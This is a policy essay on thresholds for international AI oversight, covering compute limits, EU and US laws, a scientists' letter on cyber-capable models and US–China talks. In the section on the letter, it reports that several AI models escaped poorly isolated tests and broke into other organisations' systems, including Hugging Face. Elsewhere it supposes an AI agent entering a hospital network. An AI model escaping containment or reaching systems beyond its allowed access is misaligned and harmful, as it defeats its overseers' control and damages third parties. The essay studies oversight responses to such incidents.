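Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP was higher than the training compute of any model known in 2025. Later models may have exceeded it, but outsiders cannot tell without estimates for the closed models of 2026. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier training runs as those larger than any yet carried out, which he put at 10^26 FLOP. Each record run raises this threshold, so a second run of the same size would not count.

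### Why count operations?

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly. It settles for compute mainly because a developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Perplexity, which OpenAI proposed as a measure in November 2026, has the same drawback as a capability test: the model must be at least partly trained before a developer can measure it. MIRI adapts its other reasons from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), namely that compute is roughly related to capability, that it reflects the cost of a model, and that outsiders can verify it by monitoring the chips.

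A compute threshold can also exempt most developers. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. An agency could reasonably expect to inspect 30 organisations.

That advantage depends on a high limit. According to MIRI, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many companies and universities can afford. Altman's lower cost threshold was a computer worth $10 billion. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, and that inspectors probably could not reliably find every cluster of 16 H100s.

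The paper presents the 730 days such a cluster would need to reach 10^24 as somewhat reassuring. That figure assumes the chips always run at top speed. At half speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, it would take about four years.

Companies that would have to comply are more sceptical of compute thresholds. In its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. It warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities while overloading evaluators with large, harmless ones. It accepts compute at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly argues that more training compute does not necessarily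 mean more risk.

Both have an interest in light regulation, but MIRI concedes most of the technical point. The main disagreement is about timing. A filter followed by tests works if the danger begins when a developer releases a model, but the tests come too late if it could begin during training, as MIRI and Hausenloy et al. fear.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after t years, a run at a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would originally have needed:

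3^t × 10^24 FLOP

To keep capability at its original level, regulators would have to divide the limit by 3^t instead.

| Years since the limit was set | A run of 10^24 FLOP is worth | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

In under three years, a legal training run would be equivalent to more than the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, and in just under six, to more than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence that this happens in practice, since it was near the state of the art in August 2025 with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute.

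Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a company made a similar discovery and kept it secret, the limit would be too high before any regulator knew.

The usual reply is that the limit can be lowered. Hausenloy and colleagues planned to lower theirs over time. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, who support compute thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), pair them with a mechanism for updating them. MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto it.

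This answers the mathematical objection but leaves a political one. Each reduction would make some company's planned model illegal, and that company could complain to its government. One commenter on a blog post, *On the Gladstone Report*, thought governments were very unlikely ever to lower such a threshold, and so should initially set it much lower than seems necessary. MIRI's low number makes more sense given this difficulty. MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, so part of its margin allows for the time spent negotiating.

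Lowering the limit also creates a physical problem, because the largest acceptable unmonitored cluster has to shrink at the same rate. MIRI's allowance of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after about two and a half years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers, so the allowance would fall to the power of one home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

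To slow algorithmic progress, MIRI's draft would ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would let states check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A limit like MIRI's can stay stable only if the research ban holds, but the ban is probably the weakest part of the plan because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

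MIRI restated the same limits in May 2026, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings that July. At MIRI's own rate of threefold progress a year, a limit left at 10^24 would allow as much capability a year after publication as 3 × 10^24 did at publication. That is within the delay MIRI had allowed for, but it also wrote that recent progress appeared to be much faster than threefold, which would use up the margin sooner.

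### Reasoning time, distillation and open models

Limits on training compute or perplexity do not account for what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. MIRI's draft does not limit the compute used for this reasoning; according to the draft, doing so would require more intrusive controls. Aguirre would cap this compute at 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed.

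In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 10^13 tokens of training text for a model with 10^10 parameters. Training the small model takes:

6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is below the bans at 10^24 FLOP. But training the large model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating the text took another 2 × 10^25, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Aguirre's definition of training compute includes earlier computation that shaped the training data, so it would count all of this, a total of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI counts each training run separately. It would ban training another model this large, but a developer could still use an existing one to train a small model if the inspectors approved.

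Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. An agency might spend that long arguing over a single model, and by then people could have an open equivalent on their own computers. A ban on future training does not remove those copies. Capability thresholds have the same problem, because a regulator that finds a dangerous ability in an open model cannot recall the model.

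### The scientists' letter on cyber-capable models

The letter of 13 October 2026 proposes an international body to oversee AI models with advanced cyber capabilities, but sets no compute limit. Its signatories come from 34 countries and include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) counted 406 of them. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, developers would at first have to *air-gap* such a model (cut it off from outside networks) and accept independent oversight.

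The new body would set standards for containment and for deciding when a model could safely have outside connections. Developers would have to report containment failures to it, and it would eventually publish its register of serious incidents. The signatories want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work out the rest.

Several models had recently escaped poorly isolated tests and reached other organisations' systems, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the signatories do not think developers can yet predict what such models will do. They favour containment because it does not require that prediction. A developer can train and test a model in isolation, then open connections one at a time, whereas MIRI would stop the training itself.

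The letter's threshold also avoids the problems with counting FLOP. It covers a small distilled model that can break into a bank but not a huge model that only forecasts the weather. But the letter sets no minimum for what counts as "cyber-capable". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity six weeks earlier, clearly qualifies, so by the letter's reasoning the body was already needed. It is much less clear whether the term covers a modest coding model that can find simple flaws in a website, and a small company would need to know before connecting one to the internet.

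Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He considers the recent incidents mainly engineering failures rather than evidence of existential risk. The letter partly supports his view, describing some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If he is right, better isolation is still the remedy, but the case for a new international body is weaker because companies could fix their own test environments. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems.

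Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, accepts that basic measures could have prevented some of the breaches. He compares the proposed body to air accident investigation, where every airline learns from one company's crash, and says that countries can share incident reports without adopting the same regulations. Such a body would have less power than the IAEA, but regulators could use its records to learn which abilities lead to escapes. They would need that evidence to define a test for "cyber-capable".

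## Why no trigger brought an agency into being

The scientists' letter of October 2026 did not specify how good at cyberattacks a model must be before an international body should oversee it. Most other calls for an agency are similarly inexact. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states had to be more exact, because a company cannot follow a law without knowing whether it applies. None of their laws creates an international agency, but they contain several parts that most agency proposals lack.

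### One model under the EU rule

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a developer plans to train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 90 days on 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The rule then works as follows:

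1. *Estimate.* The run will use nine times the threshold and, at a steady pace, will pass 10^25 FLOP on about the tenth day. The developer knows this before it starts. As Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out, the Act expects as much because training takes considerable planning.
2. *Notification.* The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. If managers commit to the run on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, even if the chips do not start until April.
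3. *Decision.* The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and publishes a list of the models it classifies. It can also add a model that nobody reported, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.
4. *Duties.* The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The evaluation includes adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave.
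5. *Fine.* If the developer breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, it would risk up to €60 million.

A developer that carries out the duties may train and sell a model above 10^25 FLOP. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, or make the developer withdraw it from the market.

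The European Commission can designate a model that used less compute than the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, so a small model distilled from a large one is not automatically exempt. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as the initial threshold, and the law still used that figure in July 2026.

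Verification is the weak part. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute. IAEA inspectors, by comparison, take their own measurements and look for facilities that a state has not declared.

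Enforcement had only just begun by late 2026. The Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, though Arab 48 notes that a request for information does not imply a breach. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents.

### Thresholds in the United States

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also combine a compute test with a revenue test. The revenue test spares small companies, which Altman also wanted his $10 billion threshold to do. But auditors can check a company's revenue more easily than the price of a computer it shares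 with others.

These laws have already made OpenAI more specific. On the All-In podcast, Altman gave no number for "significant global harm". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, includes among its severe harms a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company still decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level by what it calls "a holistic judgment", so the numbers apply to the harm and not to the capability.

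A precise threshold can also disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. As a result, the order no longer required a report when xAI released Grok 4 about six months later, though the model had used roughly five times the threshold amount of compute.

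### What the agency proposals left out

The EU rule has a fixed value, a duty to report, an authority that decides and a consequence. The table shows how fully the main proposals for international or shared oversight include these four parts, with the EU and California for comparison.

| Rule or proposal | Fixed value | Duty to report | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks | European Commission | Safety duties, with fines or withdrawal for breaches |
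| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and serious incidents | State attorney general, through the courts | Civil penalties |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | None | None specified | The new agency | Audits and limits on deployment |
| Altman, May 2024 | $10 billion, $100 billion "or whatever" | None specified | "Some sort of international agency" | Safety testing |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | None | None | Member states | They might consider an institution |
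| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Before any run above 10^22 FLOP | A technical body set up by treaty | No one may start the run |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Left to the new body | Voluntary at first | US standards body | Eventually, no sales in the United States |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None yet | Developers publish their scores | Nobody named | Developers stop training |

Only the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has all four, and no government has adopted it. Completing the other proposals would therefore not have been enough to create an agency.

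### How governments answered

The United States rejected global governance of AI several times. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that his country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit where Altman suggested something like the IAEA. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the subjects of his speech there.

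On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and he would not stifle the industry's growth. The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation.

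The administration objected to global governance as such. In these refusals it did not name any kind of model or incident that would make it reconsider, so a proponent with a better threshold would have met the same objection.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of these measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

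The accord has no capability condition either. It applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but does not specify which models count as frontier. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor could approve a model that another's would fail. The closest thing to a trigger is a remark, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that governments might one day want to "codify these steps" as AI advances. The signatories did not say how far AI would have to advance.

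On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition by 28 November. In 2023 OpenAI had used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond AGI. In American official usage, the term now covers AI products already on sale, so it no longer marks a threshold.

In June, Trump ordered a separate programme for reviewing frontier models before release. It is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring. The government had not published the framework for these reviews by 9 September, when a coalition urged Trump to release it in a letter posted by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. If the framework contained a threshold, the public could not check whether a model had crossed it.

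#### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two presidents then agreed on a channel for AI safety. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

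On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant for the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Chinese state media. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected.

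BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a news aggregator, so its claim about guardrails needs confirmation from a stronger source.

The dialogue has no known capability condition. Its alert channel has a harm trigger, "serious incidents", but the term is vague. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network and changed nothing, Beijing and Washington might disagree about whether Beijing was owed a warning.

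#### Governments that wanted more

Other governments were more willing. On 21 September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The declaration set a goal but did not specify when an institution should enforce it. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the calls made that week but asked every country for more practical measures, including licences for AI companies and a halt to work on recursive self-improvement.

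Canada proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In November the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. European officials hoped a weaker president would make agreement more likely.

### Did the proponents learn more about the risks?

Proponents who were following the evidence should have made their conditions stricter or more precise as models grew more dangerous, and explained what changed their minds. OpenAI did roughly this in the autumn of 2026. It cited a jump in capabilities when it backed new regulation, and it proposed perplexity limits after its models' scores began improving much faster. The scientists' letter also followed a series of real escapes.

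The earlier changes were mostly moves away from an agency. OpenAI dropped the agency from its recommendations in November 2025, four months after it first took precautions in case a model could help someone with biological weapons. Guterres agreed in 2024 to put off an agency until the risks got worse. Hassabis became more confident that AGI was near but asked for a smaller institution than before. New evidence explains some of what OpenAI did in 2026 but very little of the earlier changes.

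### Commercial interest

A company protecting its business would support thresholds that spared its own products, and lose interest as its products approached them. OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025 fits this well, since its cost threshold disappeared once the company was planning computers that would cross it. ABC News also points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace.

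The commercial explanation fits Guterres less well, because he has nothing to sell and his condition was vaguer than Altman's. OpenAI's perplexity proposal is also a partial exception, since a limit could stop OpenAI before some of its rivals. But OpenAI named no value for the limit, so it has not yet given anything up. MIRI, a non-profit with no AI products to protect, helped produce the most exact numbers, which also supports the commercial explanation.

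### Did the measures fail?

Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, and perplexity thresholds partly address this problem. But if this problem were why the triggers stayed vague, some proponents would probably have set a value and then withdrawn it because it failed.

Measurement problems do not explain why most proponents named no figure at all, although they are a good reason to expect revisions and probably influenced OpenAI's choice of perplexity. OpenAI and Hassabis never gave a compute figure that could fail. Altman's $10 billion threshold became outdated, but he did not give that as a reason for dropping it. The EU kept its 10^25 threshold and American states passed new compute tests, even though the weaknesses of such tests were well known by then.

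### Would governments not take part?

The outcomes are consistent with unwilling governments having been the obstacle. An exact proposal did no better than vague ones. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted had numbers and inspectors, but it depended on the United States and China, which did not take it up. Proponents also cut their requests down to what powerful states might accept. Guterres settled for compatible national systems, and Hassabis for an American body that shrank to a private standards authority without White House support.

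For comparison, Guterres's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons was specific, and most states supported negotiations. They still missed his deadline because any party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could block an agreement.

This explanation works much less well for 2023. OpenAI's May 2023 post gave no numerical threshold, even though Washington was far more open to regulation then than it later became. Senators were asking Altman for a definition, and that October the Biden administration set a compute threshold of its own.

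The refusal of governments, above all the American one, therefore best explains why there is no agency, but it does not explain why so many of the triggers were vague. Commercial interest is the likelier reason for OpenAI's vagueness, at least until 2026. Guterres depended on member states that had not agreed to an agency, and he seems to have avoided proposing much more than they would accept.

The new Congress will test this conclusion, although the president can still refuse to join an international body and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects talks on global governance to take time. If a later administration supported an agency and none was created, American opposition would seem less important than it does now.

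### In defence of vagueness

Altman and Hassabis were unelected, and a UN Secretary-General works for the member states, so none of them had the authority to decide which AI systems the world should inspect. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". A numerical threshold from OpenAI would also have raised suspicion that the company had chosen it to suit itself.

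An early figure might also have soon been out of date. Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above every model publicly known in October 2023, but less than two years later Grok 4 had exceeded it about fivefold. If a proponent had called such a figure the point of danger, and models had passed it without disaster, people might have stopped listening to the warnings.

These reasons weigh against a company or a UN official setting a threshold, but much less against suggesting one, because a suggestion binds nobody. In 2023, Senator Ossoff pressed Altman, who named persuasion and novel biological agents and left the decision to Congress. Altman's $10 billion threshold on the podcast was an offhand remark, but anyone can compare it with the price of a data centre. Guterres named a year for concluding a weapons treaty, although he had no power to conclude one.

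The European Union also found a reasonable way to deal with a threshold that becomes outdated. It set an initial threshold of 10^25 FLOP and gave the Commission the power to change it and to designate dangerous models that fall below it. OpenAI could have done something similar in November 2026. It had already published the range of scores in which it expected new capabilities, and it could have suggested the top of that range as a first limit, with a date for revising it.
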